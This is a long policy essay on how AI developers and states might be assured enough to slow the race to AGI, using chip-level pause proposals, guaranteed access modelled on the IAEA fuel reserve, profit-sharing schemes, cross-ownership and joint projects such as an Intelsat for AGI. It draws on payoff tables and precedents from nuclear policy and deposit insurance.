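RAND concludes that shortly before AGI arrives, only consequences that last beyond its arrival may still deter cheating. If a state caught cheating would also lose a benefit worth 10 after AGI arrived, such as access to the winner's systems, the necessary chance of being caught in the bottom row of the table would fall from 100% to 17%. But a state that won the race by cheating might be powerful enough to take the benefit anyway. RAND recommends setting up such arrangements early, while the threat of ordinary punishment can still back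 them up.

### Building the pause into chips

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which might last ten years, on training frontier models. Factories would stop making chips that can train such models and instead make inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but have no practical use for training new ones. Some of these chips might run only approved models.

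The startup Taalas has already made such a chip, the HC1, by building a model from Meta directly into its circuits, as AI Central's *Hardwired* describes. Chips like this are hard to sell while better models keep appearing, but three of the proposal's authors argue in Mint that a pause would make them more attractive. Companies could keep earning money from their current models, so joint restraint would cost them much less than switching everything off.

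The plan relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, dominates the packaging, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). That study describes a secret factory for frontier AI chips as infeasible today. A government that wanted to cheat would have to use old chips or spend years building its own supply chain, and its rivals would probably notice. In terms of the RAND model, the plan would raise the chance of catching a cheat and leave more time to respond.

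The plan assumes that the United States and China are in an assurance game, in which each wants to pause if it can confirm that the other is pausing. Fithian thought the supply controls could slow a superpower that refused to join, but that forcing it to pause would be much harder.

The plan's main weakness is the huge number of training chips already in use. Until inference-only chips replace them, inspectors would have to find nearly all of them and check how they were being used. Fithian accepts that the tools for this are not yet reliable. Better algorithms could also reduce the number of chips a developer would need to cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that monitoring known chips can't rule out progress in secret data centres.

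Fithian answers that a cheat would need an enormous number of chips to advance the frontier, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. *How to Catch a GPU* partly supports this. It finds that smuggling gets easier as the number of chips needed falls, but that there is no particular number at which controls stop working. Still, the protection would be weakest in the first few years, while the old chips were still running and neither side had much reason to trust the other.

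## Could guaranteed access make holding back safe?

Even with good inspectors, a developer couldn't be sure its rivals had stopped. It might hold back anyway if it were guaranteed the use of whatever they built. The simplest guarantee is money, but money can't buy a better model from a rival that won't sell. Some backstops would therefore have to provide the technology itself or its benefits.

### What would access replace?

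The value of access depends on what the lone restrainer has lost.

| Loss | Would access to a rival's system replace it? |
|---|---|
| A company's customers | Partly, at a lower profit |
| A company's capital | Partly, though investors would be backing a reseller |
| A company's staff | Hardly |
| A company's influence | Hardly |
| A state's economic benefits | Largely, given enough computing power |
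| A state's security | Only if access covers military use and survives a crisis |
| A state's bargaining power | No, and dependence could weaken it further |

A company that rented a rival's model could keep serving its customers, but it would earn less on each sale. Suppose it keeps $40 of every $100 in sales after paying to run its own model. If it rented a rival's model instead, it might keep $15. It would save the cost of training a new model, but it would still owe what it had committed to spend on chips and servers. It could use those chips to run the rival's model only if the rival gave it a copy.

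Researchers who want to build the most capable models would probably leave. Some safety researchers might stay if they could study the rival's model closely. Governments would have less reason to consult a reseller than the company that made the model.

A state's hospitals and factories can get much the same benefit from a foreign model as from a domestic one, but its armed forces can't safely depend on a supplier that might be on the other side in a war. Even in peacetime, the supplier could threaten to cut the state off during an unrelated dispute.

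Suppose that in the two-developer game, access would replace half of what a lone restrainer loses. This is equivalent to a guarantee of 2 and lowers the critical belief from 57% to 40%. If the developer thinks the supplier has only a 50% chance of delivering, the guarantee is worth 1 and the critical belief is 50%. Restraint would be a dominant strategy only with a guarantee above 4, so this level of access would not be enough on its own, even if it were perfectly reliable.

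### The nuclear fuel reserve

States already have a guarantee of this kind for nuclear fuel. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, and a plant that makes it can, with fairly small changes, enrich uranium for bombs. Some states that buy fuel abroad worry that suppliers will cut them off for political reasons, which gives them a reason, or an excuse, to build their own enrichment plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan to insure states against a cut-off.

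The reserve began with an offer made in September 2006 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. NTI would give the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if the agency raised $100 million elsewhere (Rauf, 2015). Georgia Tech's *The Nuclear Fuel Bank* adds that the IAEA had to take the lead in setting up the reserve and that all the conditions had to be met within two years.

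The United States allocated about $50 million in December 2007, but the two years were too short to raise all the matching money. NucNet reported that the deadline had moved from September 2008 to September 2009. Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union also contributed, and a $10 million pledge from Kuwait then completed the match, bringing the total to about $157 million, according to NTI. Extending a deadline reduces the pressure on other donors, but enforcing the original date would have ended a project that reached its target within months.

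The IAEA's board approved the reserve on 3 December 2010. The agency negotiated with Kazakhstan for almost three and a half years, and they signed an agreement in August 2015. According to the IAEA, the first uranium arrived on 17 October 2019 and the last on 10 December, thirteen years after the offer.

A state can buy from the reserve under these conditions:

- something has disrupted the supply to one of its power plants
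- it can't get the fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means
- it has an agreement with the IAEA that opens all its nuclear material to inspection, and it is complying
- it has signed a supply agreement and paid enough to replace what it takes

The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets these conditions, so no supplier government has a veto. Rauf describes how some governments asked the agency to get their consent before passing on uranium they had supplied. The agency's staff objected that this would defeat the purpose, and wanted to buy only uranium that came without such restrictions.

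The reserve holds 90 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, about one full load for a typical large reactor. Before using it, the buyer must collect it from the plant in Kazakhstan, transport it at its own risk, and have it converted and made into fuel rods. The reserve therefore protects a state better from a long cut-off than from a sudden one, though a reactor can run for a year or more between deliveries.

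Georgia Tech's article explains how the insurance should work. A state choosing between foreign fuel and its own enrichment plant adds the risk of a cut-off to the price of foreign fuel. Suppose foreign fuel costs $100 million a year and home production costs $130 million. If the state sees a 5% chance each year of a cut-off that would cost it $800 million, the risk adds $40 million to the cost of foreign fuel, bringing it to $140 million, so the state builds its own plant. If the reserve halves the damage from a cut-off, foreign fuel costs $120 million and the state buys abroad.

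But some states want an enrichment plant for prestige, or to keep open the option of building a bomb. A state that valued those benefits at $40 million a year would resemble the tempted developer, because it would build the plant even if the reserve removed all risk of a cut-off.

### Did the reserve change anyone's plans?

Nobody seems to have used the reserve. The host plant said it had received no requests since the reserve opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. Вологодская (2026), in *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений*, reported from the host city that all 60 containers were still there in January 2026.

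If a guarantee is never used, it may have calmed fears, or there may have been little to fear. Thousands of American banks had failed before deposit insurance began. By contrast, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences found no case in which a country with a full inspection agreement had to shut down a nuclear power plant because suppliers refused to supply fuel.

John Ritch, who led the nuclear industry's World Nuclear Association, doubted that the reserve would ever matter. He said nobody had explained why governments that refused fuel to a state in good standing would then supply it through the IAEA, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*. The agency answers that it already owns the uranium. But this applies only to the existing stock, and Toukan (2012) asked whether supplier states could be trusted to refill the reserve if it ran low.

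It is hard to find a state that gave up enrichment because of the reserve. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, before the IAEA had approved the reserve. Saudi Arabia said at first that it would buy its fuel abroad. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it later argued that it should process its own uranium and sell the fuel at a higher price. A guaranteed supply of fuel would not help a state make money from its uranium.

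The United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia in July 2026. Arms Control Today's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* reports that the text supports Saudi enrichment, but *US Signs Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (Dalton 2026) reports that President Trump denied that the deal allows it. Whether Saudi Arabia would enrich uranium was still unsettled, even though a fuel reserve had been operating for nearly seven years.

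A state doesn't have to give up enrichment to use the reserve. Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, explains that many developing countries saw fuel guarantees as a first step towards restricting their right to enrich, and that sceptical board members kept the conditions to a minimum. Even so, Ta (2012) found that many specialists in developing countries believed states would have to renounce enrichment.

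This may matter less than it seems, because a state with its own enrichment plant has little use for the reserve, so the insurance mostly benefits the states it is meant for without anyone having to check their plans. Guaranteed access to AI would be less selective, because a developer that was still racing could learn a good deal from a rival's best model. The guarantor would therefore need to confirm that the recipient had held back.

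Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, reviewed American efforts in the 1970s to keep Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan from making their own nuclear fuel. The most important factor tended to be each country's relationship with the United States. Governments were most likely to hold back if they thought the relationship was vital and believed that making fuel would endanger it. Cleary also notes that most countries could already buy fuel easily, so an international facility had little to add.

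### Protection as a substitute for weapons

A security guarantee is a strong state's promise to defend a weaker one, and it directly addresses the weaker state's fear of attack. The protected state gives up a powerful technology of its own and relies on its protector's. Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a study of South Korea and concluded that guarantees make states less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

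Comparing protected states with unprotected ones can mislead because patrons don't choose whom to protect at random. Suppose there are 100 endangered states, of which 20 would seek the bomb without protection and 10 with it. Another 100 states are safe, and only 2 of them would seek it. If a patron protects all the endangered states and none of the safe ones, 10% of protected states seek the bomb, compared with 2% of the others. Guarantees then look harmful, even though they have halved the number of endangered states seeking the bomb. If the patron instead protects only friends that would never have sought the bomb, guarantees look effective even though they have no effect.

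Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that proliferation can itself strengthen a great power's commitment to an ally. A state might then start a weapons programme partly to get better protection. If a guarantor of AI access gave the best terms to whoever seemed most likely to race, developers would have a similar reason to look threatening.

South Korea's case shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of a promise. It began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn about 20,000 troops. In 1976, under heavy American pressure, it gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The alliance protected South Korea, but it also gave Washington leverage, because Washington could withdraw that protection. A promise of AI access could work in both ways too, at least for countries that depend on the supplier for other things.

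*The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) argues that two kinds of state decide they need the bomb, very powerful ones and weak ones that lack firm security guarantees. If this carries over to AI, guarantees might persuade a middle-sized country not to build its own frontier models, but they would have much less effect on the United States or China. Neither has a stronger patron, and each would be asking the state it fears for protection.

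### What have people proposed for AI?

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) borrows from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which offered other countries the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Under the proposal, a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home, try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and share the benefits of AI to make up for the burden of regulation. The coalition would be the guarantor, and a state would qualify by accepting the rules.

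O'Keefe's plan works more like a subsidy than insurance, because members would receive the benefits even if nobody raced. The coalition would therefore have to pay when the plan succeeded, whereas a trusted guarantee in the assurance game pays out nothing. In return, members would not have to wait for someone to prove that a rival had cheated. Benefit-sharing might also discourage other countries from starting their own frontier projects, which could leave the leader with enough of a lead to slow down if it wanted to, but would not force it to.

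The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposes a version closer to current American policy. CNAS (2025) recommends secure data centres in the Gulf and elsewhere, with safeguards to keep the host countries from overtaking the United States in computing power. The United States would act as guarantor by providing computing capacity inside a partner's borders. The proposal emphasises partnership with Washington more than restraint. A new data centre can also take years to build.

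Two rivals could also promise to share every new frontier model with each other. Goldstein and Salib consider this in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025) because copying a model costs almost nothing, so the country that is behind could catch up at once. They reject it because either country could secretly keep its best model and share a worse one. They prefer joint development, in which neither side has to trust the other to hand over a finished model.

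Goldstein and Salib also point out that a model is of little use without the computing power to run it. If one country can run 10,000 copies for every one the other can run, giving both the same model doesn't make them equals. A guarantee would have to specify an amount of computing power as well as a model.

Besides the reserve in Kazakhstan, another useful nuclear precedent could be the "enrichment bond", a British plan that the IAEA approved in 2011. Under the plan, a supplier government promises to allow exports of enrichment services once the IAEA certifies that the buyer has met its obligations. Harvey notes that no court could punish a supplier that broke the promise, but refusing exports after the IAEA had certified the buyer would look purely political.

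In an AI version, a government might promise to license chips or access for any party that an agreed body had certified as holding back. Nobody would have to build a stockpile first. But the supplier would still have to be willing to deliver, which is doubtful if it is also the rival that raced.

The speed of delivery would depend on what the guarantor had promised. The timings below are rough estimates.

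| What the guarantor delivers | How soon it could help | How the supplier could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Days | Switch it off |
| A copy of a model | Days, if the recipient has enough chips | Withhold later versions |
| Chips | Months, or years if the recipient needs a new data centre | Refuse replacements and repairs |
| Money | Weeks to years, depending on disputes | Refuse to pay |

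A dispute over eligibility could cancel the advantage of fast delivery. While the IAEA's reserve was still a proposal, NTI suggested that states might want pre-approved rights to draw on it before they relied on it. AI developers would have even more reason to want such rights, because a delay of a few months could erase a developer's entire lead.

### A service or the means to make it?

Suppliers don't currently guarantee access to their strongest systems, as Anthropic's delay of Mythos showed. A developer can keep using a withheld model in its own research. A promise of access to the best *released* model would therefore leave a developer that held back alone furthest behind when its rival made a breakthrough and kept it private.

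Government policy can change quickly too. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three groups with different limits on advanced chips and on the storage of powerful models. Close allies faced almost no restrictions. By early May, a week before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration was planning to repeal it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A country that had cancelled its own AI programme in return for a place in the top group would have had to negotiate again within four months.

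A state that takes delivery of reactor fuel can use it for a year or more, whatever the supplier does next. Access to AI over the internet lasts only as long as the supplier provides it. A copy of the model is closer to fuel, since the owner can run it without the supplier's permission. But a copy doesn't give its owner the staff, data and training methods needed to build the next model. Anyone who held back alone and relied on copies for several years might find it hard to start developing AI again.

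Suppliers have good reasons to prefer a service, because they can watch how customers use it and refuse dangerous requests, which they can't do after handing over a copy. The nuclear reserve largely avoids this problem because low-enriched uranium can't fuel a bomb without further enrichment, which the buyer must promise not to carry out. No similar line separates safe AI models from dangerous ones. A model good enough to replace what a restrainer had lost might also help it attack computer networks or train a stronger successor.

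A neutral body could hold copies of the leading models and run them for eligible parties on its own chips. Those parties would get a service that no rival could switch off, and suppliers would know that the body was watching for misuse. It would need excellent security, since it would hold several companies' most valuable files.

A reserve of AI models would also need a constant supply of new ones. Uranium can sit in a steel cylinder for many years without deteriorating, so the IAEA could fill its reserve once and wait. But Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. If a racing developer stopped depositing new models, a company that depended on the reserve could lose most of its customers within half a year, although a hospital might hardly notice.

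## Could shared projects or shared profits make holding back safe?

Access to a rival's model loses value as the model ages, whereas a share of the rival's profits would last as long as the profits did. Having to pay out that share would also make racing less attractive.

In the game with temptation, a developer that raced while its rival held back got 12, more than the 10 it got when both held back. Suppose the two agree beforehand that a lone racer will give its rival a share *s* of that 12.

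| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 10 | 12*s* |
| **Race** | 12(1 − *s*) | 4 |

Racing against a restrainer stops paying when

12(1 − *s*) < 10, which simplifies to *s* > 1/6.

Holding back alone is better than joining the race when

12*s* > 4, which simplifies to *s* > 1/3.

A share above a sixth therefore removes the temptation, and a share above a third also removes the fear of being left behind, which makes restraint the dominant strategy. Between those values, the developers are again in an assurance game, with a critical belief of 2 − 6*s*.

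| Share owed by a lone racer | Critical belief |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 20% |

A guarantee paid by an outsider lets the racer keep its full 12, so it removed only the fear and turned this game into chicken. The share also needs no outside money.

These thresholds assume that the whole gain is money and that the winner pays. If half of the 12 were influence or military strength, which a company can't hand over in instalments, the necessary shares of the money would double to a third and two thirds. If the winner also paid only half the time, even a promise of all the money would be worth 3 on average, which would still remove the temptation but not the fear.

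Payment might come due only after AGI arrives, when a winner could be strong enough to refuse. The lasting consequences that RAND recommends have the same problem.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known proposal for sharing AI profits. A company would promise to give away part of any profit so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could explain it, and it would make this promise long before it had any prospect of such a profit. The amount would rise in steps, like an income tax, as the profit grew relative to the output of the world economy.

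| Part of annual profit, as a share of world output | Owed on that part |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes about $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit. That would be too little to remove the temptation in the game above, even if all of it went to a rival that had held back. On this scale, a company owes a sixth of its total profit only when that profit is about 5.7% of world output, or $15 trillion a year in the example. It owes a third when its profit is about 19% of world output, or $51 trillion.

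The money would go to the public, for purposes such as retraining people who lose their jobs to automation, so a developer that held back would receive nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories to stay competitive with companies that hadn't signed and to always have a reason to earn more, and they didn't mean to discourage racing. A version meant to reward restraint would have to pay developers that hold back, and start doing so at much lower profits.

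O'Keefe and colleagues also explain why a company's directors could lawfully sign. American courts judge a corporate gift by its expected cost when the company promised it. For a company with a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion every year from 2060, the promise would cost about $649 million in present value, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. For a company with a 10% chance, it would cost about $6.5 billion. The promise is therefore easiest to make while nobody knows who will win, and that time may be passing for today's leading developers.

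O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies could escape through loopholes or creative accounting, or simply break the contract. OpenAI's limit on its investors' profits shows that companies could also renegotiate. Microsoft's share of future profits was capped at 100 times its initial investment, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* (2026). Profits beyond the investors' limits were to go to OpenAI's nonprofit parent, according to Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026). In late 2024 new investors put in $6.6 billion on condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI changed to a structure without caps. OpenAI made the change a year later, with the agreement of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit now owns about a quarter of the company's shares, and that stake is worth a great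 deal. But it gave up its claim to nearly all the profits in the extreme case the cap was written for, in which they far exceed the investors' limits.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also had a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), who traced the clause's wording over the years, wrote that it too appeared to end, on 27 April 2026. A rival owed a share of the winner's profits might be harder to persuade to give up its claim than a partner or a parent charity, because it would lose money and gain nothing by doing so.

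### Owning part of a rival

Companies could instead own shares in one another. If two equally matched developers each gave the other a share *s* of its equity, the payoffs would be the same as in the first table. A lone racer would pass on 12*s* to the other company, and when both made the same choice the two payments would cancel. Nobody would have to prove who had raced, which is the hardest part of running a guarantee.

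Snyder (2025), in *Cross Ownership*, explains the effect with the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. When Lyft takes business from Uber, an investor who owns both gains on one holding and loses on the other, so managers who act for all their owners have less reason to compete. Snyder also mentions Uber's exit from China in 2016, when Uber gave up an expensive contest with Didi in return for a stake in Didi, and so a share of its rival's gains.

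AI companies already share many investors. *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren't Picking Sides* reports that about 30 of the investors in both companies are hedge funds, private equity firms or wealth managers, and the rest are angel investors or venture capital firms. But each owns too little of either company to have much influence over its managers. The game required each company to own more than a third of its rival.

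Staff incentives matter as well as shareholders'. *Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, argues that people and companies with large stakes in future profits push OpenAI and Anthropic towards maximising profit, even though both have tried to limit their shareholders' power. AI startups are especially exposed to this pressure because they depend on scarce researchers and on the resources of large technology companies. A researcher paid in Anthropic shares gets richer if Anthropic wins, so paying part of that salary in a rival's shares would weaken the researcher's incentive to race.

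Courts could protect a shareholder against the cruder kinds of cheating, but it would be harder to stop a winner from keeping its profits inside the company for years, or a government from taking the company over. American law is an obstacle to the swap itself, because the Clayton Act bars a company from buying shares in another where this may substantially lessen competition, and the swap is meant to weaken competition.

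It would also weaken competition over prices and quality. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* accepts the general trade-off, arguing that combining rivals is good when a technology might cause an existential catastrophe, because faster progress could then be bad. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, is more favourable to competition, arguing that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

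### A common fund

With a common fund, each developer would pay a deposit to an independent body before anyone had won. A developer that raced alone would forfeit its deposit to the one that held back. Otherwise, the body would return all deposits. In the game with temptation, a deposit above 2 removes the temptation, and one above 4 also removes the fear. These amounts equal a sixth and a third of 12.

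| | Who owes what | When it pays | Who could make a winner pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A company owes part of a huge profit to the public | After the profit arrives | A court |
| Cross-holdings | A company owes its rivals their part of its profits | When it pays dividends, or when the rivals sell their shares | A court |
| Common fund | A lone racer owes its deposit to those that held back | As soon as the fund's managers confirm that it raced | The fund, which already has the money |

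The fund is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on a winner's cooperation. But it needs evidence of racing, and if its managers caught a racer only half the time, the deposits would have to be twice as large. The deposits would also have to be large compared with the prize, regardless of what a developer can spare today. A company with commitments as large as Anthropic's might not be able to afford them. The antitrust risk would remain too, since Felstead lists pooled resources among the kinds of cooperation it may deter.

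### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

A leader that believed this promise could slow down near the end of the race without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to AGI. It would get no guaranteed share of what the rival built, so it would have a strong incentive to decide that one of these conditions wasn't met. The promise also applies only if OpenAI is behind. Two evenly matched companies with the same policy could each believe they were ahead, and neither would stop.

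It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise. *November update*, from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the company's restructuring, lists the promise among the commitments that survived in 2025, along with the rest of the charter. But in April 2026 Sam Altman published a new set of principles that leaves it out, and Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Two months later, the charter was still on the company's website and still included the promise.

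In the new text, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could cover a joint pause, but the text names no trigger and doesn't say that OpenAI would ever give up the lead. Altman also promises to be open about when and why the company's principles change, and a rival deciding whether to slow down would do well to ask him about this principle. The promise is not a contract, so a rival would probably have no right to enforce it.

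### One project instead of several

If all the developers worked on one project, none would have a rival to fall behind. Scott Alexander has proposed a joint pause among leading companies that would end in something like this, with everyone trying to make a single system safe. Most designs for a shared project, however, involve governments and borrow from two older organisations.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets its member states share machines that none of them would build alone. Intelsat, founded in 1964, built the first global system of communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that Intelsat is the better model because AGI is likely to be mainly a commercial technology, as satellites were, rather than a scientific one. Forethought's *What an international project to develop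 AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI".

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes further, proposing that a single body, MAGIC, be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all training runs elsewhere above 10²⁴ operations. (The limit in Forethought's draft is a thousand times higher.) MAGIC would first try to build provably safe versions of existing models, and would stop if it couldn't.

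| | CERN | Intelsat in 1964 | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Mostly European states | The US, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia | Nine founders: the US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany | Any state |
| **Control** | One vote for each state | Votes based on use, with 60.1% for the US | Votes based on equity, with 52% for the US | Member states, with no voting rule given |
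| **Leaving** | Allowed (Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983) | Allowed | No exit clause | No exit terms |
| **Late joiners** | Need the members' consent | Could have at most 17% of the votes between them | Can buy from the 23% of equity set aside for them, in stages | Welcome, with a share of the benefits |

CERN is a weak precedent for restraint because its members never had to stop their own research. Germany, for instance, has run its own large accelerators. Intelsat comes closer, since its first agreements ruled out separate regional systems. But the European members gave up little by agreeing, because they had considered threatening to build a rival system and realised they lacked the technology. The Soviet Union, which had a space programme, stayed out and launched its own system in 1971, although that system remained small.

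The missing exit terms matter more for AI than they did for satellites. If a state could leave at any time with a copy of the best model, joining would only postpone its decision to race. But a state might refuse to join if it could never leave, particularly if it expected others to outvote it. One compromise would let a member leave with its money but without the models, after a notice period long enough for the others to respond. Forethought's design could support this because it would encrypt the models and divide them into parts held by different founders, and at least six of the nine would have to agree to reassemble them.

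Late joiners pose a similar problem. If they get the same terms as the founders, every state has a reason to race for another year before joining. If the terms are much worse, a state that missed the start may prefer to keep racing. Intelsat limited newcomers' combined votes but let them use the satellites. Selling equity in stages, as Forethought suggests, would let the price rise over time, which would reward early members without shutting anyone out.

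Forethought would also reward countries that hold back without joining the project. A country that verifiably kept its own training runs below the limit, and didn't attack the members, would get cheap access to some of the project's models, a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the profits. All the countries that qualified would divide 10% of the equity, half of it equally and half by population, so a serious rival such as China would get roughly 1%, far less than the third required in the game above. Most of the reassurance would have to come from the promise about sovereignty, which a country that had stopped its own AI programme could do little to enforce.

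### Would the leader join?

Sharing appeals least to the developer in the lead. A developer that expected to win four times out of five would also expect to pay its rival four times as often as its rival paid it. It might still agree if it thought the race very dangerous, but a leader that doubted the danger would see a cost and no benefit.

The United States shared satellite technology even though it was well ahead. It could have built a satellite system alone, and foreign governments had put no substantial pressure on it to share. Forethought explains that the US government wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in the eyes of developing countries, and wanted to keep the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries. It also needed other countries' consent for radio frequencies and ground stations.

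Forethought lists shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips among the reasons for the United States to join a shared AI project. Allies could also threaten to withhold the Dutch machines used to make advanced chips. These incentives seem strong enough to bring the United States into a project on its own terms. With 52% of the votes, it could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would require two thirds of the votes and the support of five other founders, but no decision could pass without the United States.

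American control makes the project easier to agree on but restrains the United States less. Forethought also wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get far enough ahead to slow down later. That would bring AGI sooner, and Forethought accepts this in exchange for being able to stop and start. A developer that joined hoping for restraint now would be joining a faster push toward AGI, though with fewer competitors.

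Negotiations might take too long in any case. Intelsat's first agreements were signed two years after the American law that authorised it. That is fast for a treaty, and it was possible because Intelsat started with a small group and left the hardest questions for later. The permanent agreements took another four years to negotiate and bring into force. AI companies lead one another by only a few months, so even two years could be too slow unless governments had a draft ready before they wanted an agreement. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest starting with national bans in the United States and a few other countries, which could later grow into a treaty.

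### Secrets and power

More members also means more people who could leak or steal the technology. An Effective Altruism Forum commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to keep the technology from spreading in a multinational project, and that this alone could make such a project undesirable. Forethought's proposal would give full technical access only to a small group of founders.

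Hausenloy and colleagues would similarly let many states join the ban but admit few people to the most sensitive research. Scientists would work in separate groups on isolated computers and accept limits on what they could do after leaving. They point out that the Manhattan Project kept its purpose secret with about 130,000 people working on it. The public didn't know, but Soviet spies inside the project passed on the design of the bomb. Strict secrecy would also mean that most member states got the benefits without learning how to build the system, and would find it hard to start again if the project failed them.

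The more completely a project ends the race, the more power it gives to those who run it. *Taking control* (2023), another proposal for MAGIC, argues that the consortium would put dangerous AI under democratic oversight, which is more than private companies offer. It is hard to tell how much oversight ordinary members would have without a voting rule. Forethought thinks an international project would be less likely to produce a dictatorship than one run by the United States alone, but worries that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

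Its main protections are the divided models and switches that would let the leaders of every founding country shut down the data centres. They would work best against a slow takeover. Computers have to decrypt a model to run it, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. A US government that seized those data centres while the model was running might therefore need only to disable the switches before its partners used them.

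## When would a guarantee fail or backfire?

A government that insures bank deposits can supervise the banks, raise enough money to cover every claim, and fully repair a loss by paying the depositor. A guarantor of AI restraint may be unable to do any of these things. Its promise could make developers careless, and the guarantor might not pay. Some losses would be beyond repair, and some claimants might seek payment without having held back.

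### Does insurance make banks take more risks?

Depositors who could lose their money have a reason to watch their bank, and they can demand higher interest or leave if it lends recklessly. Insurance removes much of that reason, so a bank can attract deposits even if its loans are risky. Deposit insurance could therefore prevent runs and still make banking crises more common. Diamond and Dybvig expected regulation to control this moral hazard.

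Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?*, studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997. Countries with explicit deposit insurance tended to be more prone to banking crises, especially if they had deregulated interest rates and had weak institutions. The harm also tended to be greater where the insurance covered more, had its own fund, or was run by the government.

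Kane and Demirguc-Kunt (2001), in *Deposit Insurance Around the Globe*, add that the effect was statistically significant in countries with weak institutions but not in those with strong ones. They also report that Eichengreen and Arteta challenged the result, finding that it no longer held when they left out developed countries and recorded only whether a country had insurance. Even in the original study, this yes-or-no measure was significant only at the 10% level. The findings are therefore stronger evidence against badly designed and badly supervised insurance than against insurance in general.

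Countries may also adopt deposit insurance because their banks are already in trouble, which would make the insurance look more harmful than it is. Calomiris and Chen (2018), in *The Spread of Deposit Insurance*, tried to avoid this bias by studying increases in cover that followed outside pressure, such as from the International Monetary Fund and the European Union. Such pressure shouldn't depend on how risky a country's banks are. They found that more generous cover led banks to lend more, particularly to households, and made crises more likely and more severe.

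The effect of a guarantee also depends on timing. *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, 2012) compared 4,109 banks in 96 countries. Banks in countries with generous insurance were riskier from 2004 to 2006 but safer during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The harm in the calm years outweighed the benefit in the crisis, though good supervision reduced the harm.

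Some studies find no harm from deposit insurance. *Deposit Insurance and Banking Sector Stability* (Kgari, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applied Calomiris and Chen's method to 31 African countries with deposit insurance between 2000 and 2021. More cover was associated with more stable banks, whose profits varied less and which lent less to the private sector. This counts against the view that insurance is most dangerous where institutions are weak, since many of these countries score poorly on corruption. Axios' *Deposit insurance isn’t the moral hazard you think it is* (2023) reports that the sociologists Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung reached a similar conclusion, finding that banks took fewer dangerous risks when the government backstop was bigger.

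Moral hazard in banking looks real but far from inevitable, and supervision seems to be the best defence against it. AI has little supervision so far, and a guarantor that relied on it would depend on inspectors with a few months' experience.

### What would an insured developer neglect?

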